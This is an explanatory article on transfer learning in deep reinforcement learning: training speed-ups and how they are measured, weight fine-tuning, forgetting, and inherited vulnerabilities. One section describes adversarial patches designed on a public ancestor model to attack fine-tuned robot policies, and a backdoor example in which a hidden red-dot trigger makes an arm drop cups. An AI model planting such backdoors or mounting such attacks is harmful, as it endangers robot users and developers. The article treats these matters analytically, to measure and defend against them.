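# Transfer learning in deep reinforcement learning: faster training and inherited vulnerabilities

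## Deep reinforcement learning, transfer and adversarial weakness

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games, make simulated bodies walk and steer simulated balloons through the stratosphere. The training is slow, so developers often use transfer learning, in which a new system starts from something an earlier system learned. This raises the question of how much training it saves, and the security question of whether the new system inherits the earlier one's weaknesses along with its skills.

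### States, actions and rewards

When a robot arm has to pick up a cup, the *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and whether the gripper is open. The *agent*, here the program that controls the arm, responds to each state with an *action*, such as a small turn of the elbow. Physics then produces the next state, following rules called the *dynamics* of the task, which the agent does not know in advance. After every action the agent also receives a number, the *reward*, which the designer might set to 1 at the moment the cup leaves the table and to 0 at all other times. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the arm succeeds or runs out of time.

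A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that fits the arm well. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker grasp scores higher. The factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. If the arm needs five seconds to reach the cup, a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.08 at the first movement.

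Two further functions describe how good a situation is. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and keeps to the policy afterwards. With the open gripper around the cup, V is high. Q is high for "close the gripper" and low for "pull back". An agent that knew the Q-function of the best possible policy would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the largest Q in every state. That function satisfies a recursive equation:

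Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′,a′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states.

### What the neural network does

For a small maze, a program can keep Q in a table with one entry per state and action. Joint angles vary continuously, so no table can hold them all. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable *weights* that takes in a state and outputs estimates. The deep Q-network (DQN), a standard design for Atari video games, outputs one Q estimate for each available action. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns. The agent stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. Training then draws old records at random and adjusts the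 weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where a slightly older copy of the network computes the second Q.

Suppose the network's rating for "close the gripper" is 0.50, the reward for that step is 0, and the best action in the next state has a rating of 0.80. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79, so training raises the 0.50 towards 0.79. A training run consists of millions of such corrections.

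Finding the action with the largest Q is difficult when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. Many robot controllers therefore use a network that outputs the action directly, or a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to higher returns. A second network, the *critic*, often estimates values to steady training. If the state is a camera image, the first part of the network acts as an *encoder*, which turns the pixels into a much shorter list of features, and the later layers turn those features into a movement. The weights store what the agent has learned, so a developer can transfer a skill to another agent by copying the file that contains them.

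### Why it takes so long

An untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever lifts the cup, so nearly every episode ends with a return of zero, which gives the network almost nothing to learn from. This is the problem of *sparse reward*. When a grasp does succeed by chance, the correction described above first raises the estimate for the final step, then for the step before it, and so on backwards over many updates. The agent must also keep trying actions that look inferior, in case one turns out to be better, and most of those trials are wasted.

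Designers can add hints, such as a small reward for moving closer to the cup, but hints can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Murphy mentions a football-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly and ignore the match.

Deep reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation even for old video games. One DQN run of 400 million frames took Agarwal and colleagues seven days on an already dated type of graphics processor, and they estimated that the usual benchmark, with five runs on each of more than 50 games, takes over 1,000 GPU days. Physical robots also wear out as they practise and eventually have to be replaced, as Taylor and Stone point out in *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*.

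### Imitation learning

Another way to train the arm is *imitation learning*, in which a person steers it to the cup a few hundred times and the network learns to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning with states as inputs and actions as labels. It needs no reward or exploration, but small errors add up. One slightly wrong movement takes the arm into a state that no demonstration covers, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this to some degree because the agent trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

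Many systems combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the Go program, began with behaviour cloning on human games and then moved to reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for security because most of the direct tests concern *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to actions. Developers usually build a VLA by further training a pretrained vision-language model on recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a public model that attackers have studied closely, learned by imitation in this way. Results about OpenVLA are good evidence about which vulnerabilities copied weights can pass on, but weaker evidence about agents that went through long reinforcement learning afterwards, since that training may change the weights in different ways and by different amounts.

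### What can be transferred

The task or model where something was learned first is the *source*, and the one where a developer reuses it is the *target*. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define transfer as learning a target policy from two bodies of information, one from the source and one from the target itself. *Training from scratch* is then the special case in which the source information is empty and the network starts from random weights. The source information can take several forms:

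- **Weights.** The developer copies a trained network, or some layers of it, and continues training on the target, which is *fine-tuning*. The copy can be quite small. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), it covers only the first layer of the critic networks, which moves from a reaching task to a pushing or sliding task.
- **An encoder.** Only the part that processes images moves across, and the layers that choose actions start fresh. The encoder may come from a network that never controlled anything.
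- **A teacher's outputs.** The new agent, the *student*, trains partly to match the action probabilities of an existing policy, the *teacher*. Training a network to match another's outputs is *distillation*. No weights change hands, so the two networks can have different designs.
- **Stored data.** Agarwal and colleagues gave their students the last million steps that the teacher had recorded, a hundredth of the data behind the teacher's own training.
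- **A library of policies.** In a method by Fernández and Veloso that Taylor and Stone describe, the agent in a new maze sometimes follows an old policy, sometimes explores and sometimes follows the policy it is currently learning. Old policies that earn more get more use, and a finished policy joins the library only if it differs enough from those already there.

Transfer can also use a value function or a learned model of the dynamics. The transfer methods differ greatly in their effect on security. A copied network responds to every possible image exactly as the source did, including images nobody has tried, at least until fine-tuning changes it. A student network learns only from the teacher's outputs on the inputs that come up in training.

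### How source and target can differ

Sometimes the task stays the same and only the agent is new. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this agent-to-agent transfer, which needs no translation between tasks. In other cases, any component of the task can differ. The reward changes if the arm must pour from the cup instead of lifting it. The dynamics change if the cup is full, or if the source was a simulator with the wrong friction. The appearance changes with a new kitchen or different lighting, though the right movements stay the same. The body changes if the policy moves to an arm with an extra joint.

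Copying weights is hardest when the agent has a new body, because the network's inputs and outputs no longer match. Taylor and Stone illustrate the problem with Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball. The player on the ball has 13 state variables and three actions when three keepers face two opponents, but 19 variables and four actions when four face three. Transfer needs a mapping between the two versions, such as one that treats the new action "pass to the third-closest teammate" as if it were "pass to the second-closest". A person often writes this mapping by hand, though some algorithms learn it.

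Developers also differ in how much they can train a policy on the target. *Transfer Learning for Customized Car Racing Environments* (2026) distinguishes *zero-shot transfer*, where the policy must work on the target with no further training, from *few-shot transfer*, which allows a limited number of trials.

Reuse can also do harm. In the game Giveaway, players try to lose the ball as quickly as possible, so an agent that starts Keepaway with values learned in Giveaway is biased toward giving the ball away, the opposite of its new goal. *Negative transfer* occurs when the target agent learns more slowly or performs worse than one trained from scratch.

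### Adversarial examples, patches and backdoors

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes it as an attack on a finished model, in which the attacker changes the input but not the model. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the output, change the pixels slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeat. The altered image may look unchanged to a person.

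A more practical attack on robots is the *adversarial patch*, a printed or pasted pattern that covers a small part of the camera's view. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used patches that fill 5% of the image. They optimised each patch under random rotation, shear, brightness and placement so that it would work from many angles and on many images. In the cup example, the patch would be a sticker on the table that makes the arm reach for the wrong place. An attacker without access to the target model can design the sticker on a *surrogate model* and hope that it also works on the target.

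A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears. An attacker might add training episodes in which the cup has a red dot and the gripper opens too early. The trained arm then handles ordinary cups well and passes its tests, but drops any cup with a red dot. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. A supplier can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the model before passing it on.

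Unlike an ordinary adversarial weakness, a backdoor is planted deliberately. The attacker who plants it knows the trigger from the start and can choose one that no tester would think of. The weakness that a patch exploits is an unintended by-product of training, so an attacker has to search for it. NIST warns that organisations become more exposed to attack as they rely more on pretrained models, whether they fine-tune them or use them unchanged.

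### When a vulnerability counts as inherited

In the threat model of *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), an attacker designs one patch on a public vision-language-action (VLA) model, then uses it against robots running private models that other people fine-tuned from that VLA for tasks unknown to the attacker. If the patch makes a robot fail, the failure alone does not establish that the robot's model inherited the flaw from the public VLA.

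An *inherited vulnerability* is a weakness that the target agent would lack, or have less of, had it been trained without the source model. The definition compares the target agent with one trained without the source, which often does not exist. For example, suppose two cup-lifting arms have the same design and target training, but arm A started from a public model and arm B from random weights. With a plain grey sticker in view, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 75%. With the attacker's sticker, A falls to 40% and B to 70%. The attack lowers A's success rate by 40 percentage points and B's by 5, so 35 points of A's loss come from the source. If B had also lost 40 points, the attack on A would have been just as successful, but none of A's loss would have been inherited.

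The grey sticker serves as a control, because any object in front of a camera blocks part of the view. In tests by Pang and colleagues, OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its simulated tasks with a clear view and 48.15% with a blank grey patch. A patch designed on its *ancestor model*, the vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned to make OpenVLA, lowered the figure to 33.2%. The blank patch alone therefore accounts for more than half of the total drop, and only the remaining 15 points can be evidence of an inherited vulnerability.

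Those 15 points do seem to depend on ancestry. A patch made on a model that shares OpenVLA's language component but has a different image encoder left success at 43.78%, and one made on a model that is not an ancestor left it at 48.73%, no worse than the blank patch. This is a good control, but it changes the model used to make the patch and keeps the victim the same. The study still lacks arm B, an OpenVLA trained without its ancestor. Training one would be expensive and perhaps not very informative, since a large network trained only on robot data might perform so badly that an attack could hardly make it worse. Retraining from a different ancestor would probably be a more useful comparison.

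The choice of attack matters even when an experiment includes arm B. B would almost certainly have weaknesses of its own, and an attacker with access to its weights could find them. But B lacks the particular weakness that an outsider can prepare to exploit by working on a public model, without touching the robot. Reuse can therefore make an agent easier to attack from a distance even if it makes the agent no more fragile overall, and researchers have to specify which of the two an experiment measures.

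Inheritance is easier to test with backdoors, because an experimenter can fine-tune one agent from a source with the backdoor and another from a clean copy of the same source, show both the trigger, and attribute any difference in behaviour to the backdoor.

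## How a training speed-up is measured, and why a head start helps

To measure how much transfer shortens training, researchers train one agent starting from the source and another from scratch on the same target, and test both at intervals. Plotting the test scores against the number of training steps gives each agent's *learning curve*. The reported saving depends on which feature of the curves they compare, whether they count the source's own training, and how many times they repeat the experiment.

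### Four measures

Let h(t) be an agent's average score on the target after t steps of target training. For the cup-lifting arm, h could be the share of attempts that succeed. Write h₁ for the agent with transfer and h₀ for the agent trained from scratch. Taylor and Stone describe these measures:

- **Jumpstart** is h₁(0) − h₀(0), the difference before any target training. If the arm with transfer lifts the cup in 20% of its first attempts and the untrained arm in none, the jumpstart is 20 percentage points.
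- **Time to threshold** is T(τ) = min{t : h(t) ≥ τ}, the number of steps before the score first reaches a chosen level τ. The speed-up is T₀(τ)/T₁(τ).
- **Final performance** is the value of h once the curve has levelled off.
- **Transfer ratio** is A₁/A₀, where A is the area under a learning curve, or the total reward collected during training.

The term "transfer ratio" has other meanings. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) uses (A₁ − A₀)/A₀, so a ratio of 0.4 means a 40% gain there but a 60% loss under Taylor and Stone's definition. Zhu and colleagues divide the final performances instead of the areas. Both area-based versions divide by zero if the agent trained from scratch never scores. In one of Azran and colleagues' configurations, that agent scored 0 on every run and the ratio came out infinite.

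The measures can also disagree. In three of Azran and colleagues' navigation tasks, where the walls moved between source and target, the transfer agents started the target task with an average return between 0.31 and 0.49, out of a maximum of 1. But the area under their curves was only 7% or 8% larger than from scratch, presumably because the agents trained from scratch caught up early in a run of four million steps. In the Atari experiments in *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), none of the four transfer runs had a jumpstart, but two of them reached the threshold after 357 and 319 epochs, against 435 from scratch. The other two took 746 and 872 epochs, a clear case of negative transfer that the jumpstart figures would not have shown.

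### Counting the source cost

Suppose the arm needs 10 million steps from scratch to reach an 80% success rate and 4 million with transfer, and that the source took 5 million steps to train. On target training alone, the speed-up is 10/4, or 2.5 times. With the source cost included, it is 10/(4 + 5), or about 1.1 times. If ten targets share the source, each bears half a million steps of its cost, and the speed-up is 10/4.5, or 2.2 times. For a source cost C shared by n targets,

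speed-up = T₀ / (T₁ + C/n)

A developer who downloads a public source model gets the full 2.5-times speed-up because the model is already trained, but a laboratory that has to train the source model itself, for a single robot, gains very little.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) uses the term *weak transfer* for results that don't count source training and *strong transfer* for results that do, for instance by shifting the transfer curve to the right. According to Taylor and Stone, most researchers don't count source training. This is reasonable when source steps take much less time or money than target steps, as when the source is a simulator and the target is a physical robot. In such cases, it may make more sense to count hours or money than steps.

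In Taylor and Stone's example from Keepaway, the simulated football exercise, four keepers playing three opponents needed just over 30 hours of simulated play to learn from scratch to hold the ball for 11.5 seconds on average. When they had first trained for just over 20 hours on the three-against-two version, they needed just under 9 more hours on the four-against-three version. Transfer therefore made target training more than three times faster but saved almost no time overall. Cutting the source training from 6,000 episodes to 250 did reduce the total. Simulations in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) also suggest that a source can be useful before it is fully trained. The target agent lost less reward when the source agent had worked out more of the source task's hidden structure, and this benefit began well before the source agent had worked out all of it.

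The speed-up for language models also depends on whether the source training is counted. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then used the resulting changes in its output probabilities to guide a model twice as large. Adapting the larger model took about 15% of the time that direct reinforcement learning took, a speed-up of almost seven times. When the smaller model's training was included and spread over four targets, the projected saving was 15.3%, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. These figures imply that the source run took nearly three times as long as one direct run, so a developer with three targets or fewer would lose time.

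### The choice of threshold

The 2.5-fold speed-up in the example above applies to a success rate of 80%. The same two invented arms could look very different at other thresholds:

| Success rate required | Steps from scratch | Steps with transfer | Speed-up | Speed-up with source cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 million | 1 million | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 10 million | 4 million | 2.5 | 1.1 |
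| 95% | 14 million | 16 million | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Curves can cross like this when habits from the source help the arm early on but hinder the last improvements. Zhu and colleagues point out that a low threshold mainly measures how quickly an agent adapts, while a threshold near the best possible score measures how well it masters the task. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the curves can therefore largely choose the result. Azran and colleagues avoid picking a threshold by averaging the time to threshold over all thresholds, but an average can hide that the curves cross.

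### The number of random seeds

Two runs of the same training program usually end with different scores, because chance determines the initial weights and many of the actions that the agent tries. A number called the *random seed* fixes these chance events, and researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much the results vary. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores between seeds, detecting a true difference Δ between two methods takes about

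n = 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

seeds for each method, given a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to a measured σ of 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points requires 16 seeds, 3 points require 44, and 2 points require 99. Azran and colleagues used five seeds, which is enough for large effects only.

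Averages over a few seeds are especially unreliable when each run either succeeds or fails outright. In MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to get up a hill, one learning algorithm in *RLDISCOVER* (2026) averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. A successful run scores about −130 and a failed one exactly −200. Two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten. If each run has a one-in-five chance of failing, at least two out of three runs will fail about 10% of the time.

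Time to threshold also depends on luck within a single run, because it is set by the first test that reaches τ. An arm with a true success rate of 70% will reach 75% in about a third of 32-attempt tests. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured this effect while comparing agents with and without memory in a small grid world. A run passed if two tests in a row reached 75%. Retesting the saved networks from 30 runs, with new random choices but no further training, changed whether eight of them passed.

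Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 10-point gap would take 93 seeds using the share of runs that pass, 11 using final success, and 3 using the area under the curve. The last figure makes the area measure look somewhat better than it is, since the two agents differed by 25 points in final success but only 6 in area. Although these results come from one task and one algorithm, a speed-up based on a single threshold and three to five seeds is weak evidence unless the effect is large.

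### A better starting estimate

One reason why a head start helps comes from the recursive equation for Q*. If a program knows the rewards and dynamics of a task, it can compute Q* by *value iteration*. It starts with any table of Q-values and, in each sweep, replaces every entry with R(s,a) + γ · E[max Q(s′,a′)]. The reward term is exact, so any error in a new entry comes from the old table, and the equation multiplies that error by γ. The largest error in the table therefore shrinks at least by the discount factor with each sweep:

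‖Qₖ − Q*‖ ≤ γᵏ · ‖Q₀ − Q*‖

Reducing the error from E to ε takes at most about ln(E/ε)/ln(1/γ) sweeps. With γ = 0.99 and a required error of 1, a table that starts with an error of 100 needs at most about 458 sweeps. One that starts with an error of 10 needs at most about 229, so the head start halves the maximum number of sweeps.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, smaller improvements help much less. Cutting the initial error from 100 to 50 saves only 69 sweeps. The speed-up also depends on the threshold. If the required error is 0.01, the better table still saves 229 sweeps, but training without it takes 916, so the speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.3 times.

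Deep networks lack this guarantee. Adjusting the weights to correct the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, sometimes for the worse, and errors can grow from one update to the next. A smaller error also does not always mean better behaviour. Estimates that are all 100 too high still rank the actions correctly. When two actions have similar values, though, a small error can make the agent choose the wrong one. A good starting estimate often speeds up deep reinforcement learning, but the mathematics of value iteration does not guarantee that it will.

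*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, September 2026) tested a learned starting estimate for Q-learning, which applies a similar update one experienced step at a time. The Q-learning used tables instead of deep networks, so theoretical guarantees were available. Banerjee and Tsukamoto fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer language model, to read a maze written out in rows of digits and predict its Q-table. They then ran a cautious form of Q-learning that allows for partly wrong dynamics, starting from either the prediction or a table of zeros. Their error bound is made up of a part that is proportional to the initial error and shrinks with training, and a part due to random sampling that doesn't depend on the starting estimate.

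In their plots for mazes of 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 squares, the error starts lower and falls faster with BERT's prediction. For one 13 × 13 maze, they compare progress after one to three episodes with the prediction to progress after 15 episodes of ordinary Q-learning. They do not give an average speed-up. A head start also saves less training at their discount factor of 0.7 than at a higher one. In value iteration, starting with a tenth of the error saves six or seven sweeps at 0.7, compared with 229 at 0.99.

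Preparation took a long time for such small mazes. For each maze size, Banerjee and Tsukamoto used 30,000 examples, and generating them and training BERT took about 20 hours, or 2.4 seconds per example, including the time to solve the maze. If their program solved the mazes one after another on the same machine, ordinary Q-learning takes at most 2.4 seconds per maze. Even a perfect prediction would then have to help with about 30,000 new mazes before it saved as much time as the preparation took. The experiment supports the idea that a better estimate speeds up learning, but it does not show that the method saves time overall.

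### Finding the reward at all

A head start can save far more for an agent that learns by trial and error than for value iteration, because the agent first has to find the reward, whereas value iteration updates every state in each sweep. For example, a task might require 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, with one error ending the episode and the only reward coming after the last choice. An agent that chooses at random needs an average of 2²⁰ episodes, or about a million, to see its first reward. If an existing policy makes the first 15 choices correctly, the agent has only five left to make, and the average falls to 2⁵, or 32.

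Once the agent has learned those five choices, the guide can stop one choice earlier. The agent then needs two more episodes on average to find the right option there, and two more for each earlier choice. An agent that remembers every success would learn the whole chain in about 62 episodes. The training method *jump-start reinforcement learning* uses this idea. A copied network can have a similar effect without a separate guide if its first actions already take the agent most of the way to the goal.

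A guide can help even if it makes mistakes. If it makes each of its 15 choices correctly 90% of the time, the first reward takes about 155 episodes instead of 32, still far fewer than a million. But if it always gets the third choice wrong, the agent never reaches the reward while the guide is in control, and would do better choosing at random.

Transfer can speed up training enormously on tasks like this, but the speed-up is hard to measure. With a limit of 100,000 episodes, only about one in eleven runs from scratch would find the reward even once. A researcher who tried five seeds would probably see all five fail, and could then give only a lower bound for the speed-up.

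## Copying a trained network's weights and fine-tuning them

Fine-tuning a copied network can save most of the training on the target task when the source and target tasks are the same. Between different Atari games, it has more often slowed learning than sped it up.

### What to copy, freeze and reset

The developer first chooses which layers to copy, commonly all except the last, which has one output per action and so rarely fits a new task. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, moved networks between Atari games this way and gave each copy a new last layer with random weights. The input layer needed no change because the images from every game were the same size.

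The developer can also *freeze* some copied layers, which keeps their weights fixed while the other layers train. Freezing preserves what those layers learned from the source task, but it limits the target agent to features that suited that task.

Fine-tuning everything at once is risky when some layers are new. A randomly initialized last layer produces meaningless Q estimates at first, and backpropagating the resulting large errors can destroy useful features in the copied layers. One precaution is to train the new layer alone first. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) did this with a critic, which they added to a network that lacked one because it had learned by imitation. They trained the critic for 500 million steps with everything else frozen.

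The *optimiser*, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, also needs care. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each change by running averages of earlier corrections to the same weight, and a new layer has no earlier corrections to average. After altering a network at OpenAI, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*) set the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each weight change, to zero for several hours. This let the averages settle before any weight moved.

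The developer can also carry over the *replay buffer*, the store of past steps that DQN learns from. If the buffer starts empty, the first updates come from a few similar episodes. Agarwal and colleagues reloaded the source's buffer along with its weights. Reusing the buffer makes sense only if the old steps still describe the target correctly.

Whether fine-tuning helps can also depend on the learning rate. In one study, Atari agents that had almost stopped improving gained nothing from further training at the original rate. At a lower rate, one million more frames raised the average score by 50% for agents trained with an older optimiser and by 25% for agents trained with Adam. Some of this gain probably has little to do with transfer, since a lower learning rate often helps at the end of any long training run.

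### Transfer between Atari games

Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, copied two or four of a network's five layers between three games, with three runs for each combination. The benefit depended mostly on the target game. On Krull, fine-tuning the copied layers sped up learning and raised the final score. On Berzerk, it made almost no difference, even when the source was Berzerk itself. On River Raid, the agent trained from scratch learned faster and finished with a higher score than every fine-tuned agent. When four copied layers were frozen, no agent learned a useful policy for River Raid, even if the layers came from an agent that played River Raid well.

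Sabatelli and Geurts ran a much larger test, with 90 pairs of games for each of two learning algorithms. One was double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and the other was DQV, which learns V and Q together. They measured the relative change in the area under the learning curve, with these results:

| Algorithm | Area larger by over 10% | Within 10% | Area smaller by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQV | 23 pairs | 18 pairs | 49 pairs |
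| Double DQN | 7 pairs | 53 pairs | 30 pairs |

Sabatelli and Geurts conclude that transfer is negative in most cases. Their DQV results support this, but with double DQN, copying usually made little difference. The direction of transfer also mattered. With DQV, starting from a Boxing network increased the area under the learning curve for Fishing Derby by 55%, while starting from a Fishing Derby network cut the area for Boxing by 89%. Similarity between games did not prevent negative transfer. Ms Pacman and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, yet starting from a Ms Pacman network cut the area for Bank Heist by 98%.

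To find out why, they used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. They made four versions and copied networks between them, and all twelve transfers did worse than training from scratch. They then gave each network a new last layer and trained it again on the version it came from. When they trained only that layer, the agent soon played almost perfectly. When they trained all the layers, the agent always ended up worse than one trained from scratch. In one version it caught about 80% of the balls instead of nearly all, though its area under the learning curve was still 39% larger than that of the agent trained from scratch because it had improved faster at the start.

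This fits the explanation that a random last layer disrupts the copied layers. However, Tyo and Lipton found that fine-tuning usually worked better than freezing.

Transfer clearly helped in one version of Catch, where the agent received a reward only after five catches in a row. Training from scratch made no progress on this version, but a network pretrained on ordinary Catch learned it. The pretrained network's advantage in finding the sparse reward outweighed the poor transfer of features.

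More recent results are still mixed. In *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025), a network trained on Pong did not learn Breakout any faster, although both games use a paddle and a ball. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), starting from a Space Invaders network lowered a DQN agent's final Pong score from 11.8 to 5.9 but raised its Breakout score from 4.2 to 5.5.

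### More training on the same game

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned agents on the same games they had been trained on, which avoids most of these problems. Because the task is the same, every layer still fits and the old replay buffer remains valid. They started with a DQN trained for 200 million frames, then switched to Adam and a lower learning rate. After only 20 million more frames, the fine-tuned agents matched the average performance over ten games of a DQN trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million frames.

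The speed-up is 20 times (400/20) if only target training is counted. It falls to about 1.8 times (400/220), a saving of 45%, if the source's 200 million frames are included. If ten projects start from the same source, each one's share of those frames is 20 million, and the speed-up is 10 times (400/40).

Even the lower figure probably overstates the effect of copying. Unlike ordinary DQN, the fine-tuned agent also used *three-step returns*, which add up three real rewards before relying on an estimate. An agent trained from scratch with the same improvement might have needed fewer than 400 million frames. The figure also depends on the score threshold. The source's learning curve was almost flat by 200 million frames, and if the Adam agent's curve flattened similarly, a small difference in score corresponds to a very large number of frames.

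In their simulated balloon task, a fine-tuned copy of the source controller also did better than every other agent, including students trained with QDagger, a teaching method that doesn't copy weights. The source controller had trained for 40 days on a commercial simulator that covered a wider region than the target task, and no agent trained from scratch for 10 to 12 hours matched it. Fine-tuning saves a lot of training time only if those 40 days aren't counted.

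### Forgetting

Suppose the cup from the earlier examples is now in a closed cupboard, and the source policy can lift cups but has never opened a door. At first, the arm never gets past the door, so every correction to the weights concerns opening it. The same weights also control lifting, so each correction changes the lifting movements slightly, and with no cup in view, training doesn't correct the resulting errors. By the time the arm can open the cupboard, it may have lost the ability to lift the cup, in which case the transfer has saved no training time.

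Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its policy has only two adjustable numbers, w and b:

P(right) = σ(w·o + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. Suppose c = 0.1 and the source has learned only the way back, with w = −0.3 and b = −3. The agent then goes right about 5% of the time, as it should on the way back, but it must learn to go right on the way out. Because o is so small, training mostly changes b, which affects both directions equally. Once the agent goes right 95% of the time on the way out, it also goes right about 94% of the time on the way back, and walks away from home.

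With c = 1, w = −3 and b = 0, the conflict disappears because the observation alone determines the direction. In the experiments, forgetting was indeed worse for small c, and also when the apple was further away, since the agent took longer to reach the part of the task it had already learned.

They found the same pattern in a simulated robot that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall. The source could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning by reinforcement learning was no better than training from scratch. They then added a penalty for departing from the source policy π* in stored states from its own training:

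penalty = average over stored states s of D(π*(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

Here D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows the more they differ. With this penalty, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

Forgetting can also begin with small errors. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a network to play the dungeon game NetHack. It had first learned by imitation from 115 billion steps played by AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules, and scored just over 5,000 points. Its mistakes meant it rarely got beyond the first level, so reinforcement learning gave it little practice on the deeper ones. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score, and the agent never recovered. When they penalised departures from the source policy in the states the agent visited, the score rose to over 10,000, twice the previous best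 for a neural network.

That second penalty failed on the robot task because it also made the agent imitate the source at stages the source had never learned. Any such penalty can make an agent keep its source's mistakes. It would presumably preserve security weaknesses too, but the experiments did not test this.

A fine-tuned network can keep some of the source network's behaviour even after it loses the skill to complete the old task. In one robot task, success fell to zero after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the network still gave a high probability to some of the source's correct actions. A developer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning has removed a weakness just because the agent no longer performs the old task.

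The evidence from larger models concerns a slightly different problem, the loss of abilities that the new task does not need. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and large pretrained robot models in *RL's Razor*. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. They argue that many policies can solve the new task, and that an agent learning from its own actions tends to reach one close to its starting policy, while supervised training can pull the model much further away. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot.

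A stable average score can hide severe losses on individual tests. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on one subject at a time. The average score on other tests stayed flat, but some scores fell by as much as 67% while unrelated ones rose. Their method constrains the model's outputs on inputs that need not resemble the tasks it protects, and it kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1%. Every other method they tried lost at least 36% on some test. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replay reduced the losses on mathematics and coding problems that further training did not recover.

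### Loss of plasticity

Long training can reduce a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning from new data. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes a unit's sum below zero for every state, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect its output, so training stops updating them and the unit contributes nothing to later learning.

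Growing weights can have a similar effect, because a step that changes a weight of 1 by 10% changes a weight of 10 by only 1%. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links this decline in relative change to loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of it. This conflicts with the low rate that worked for Agarwal and colleagues, so a developer may have to choose between protecting old skills and learning new ones.

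Researchers don't agree on a single cause. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory based on how an agent's training objective changes with every update, which in effect begins a new task each time.

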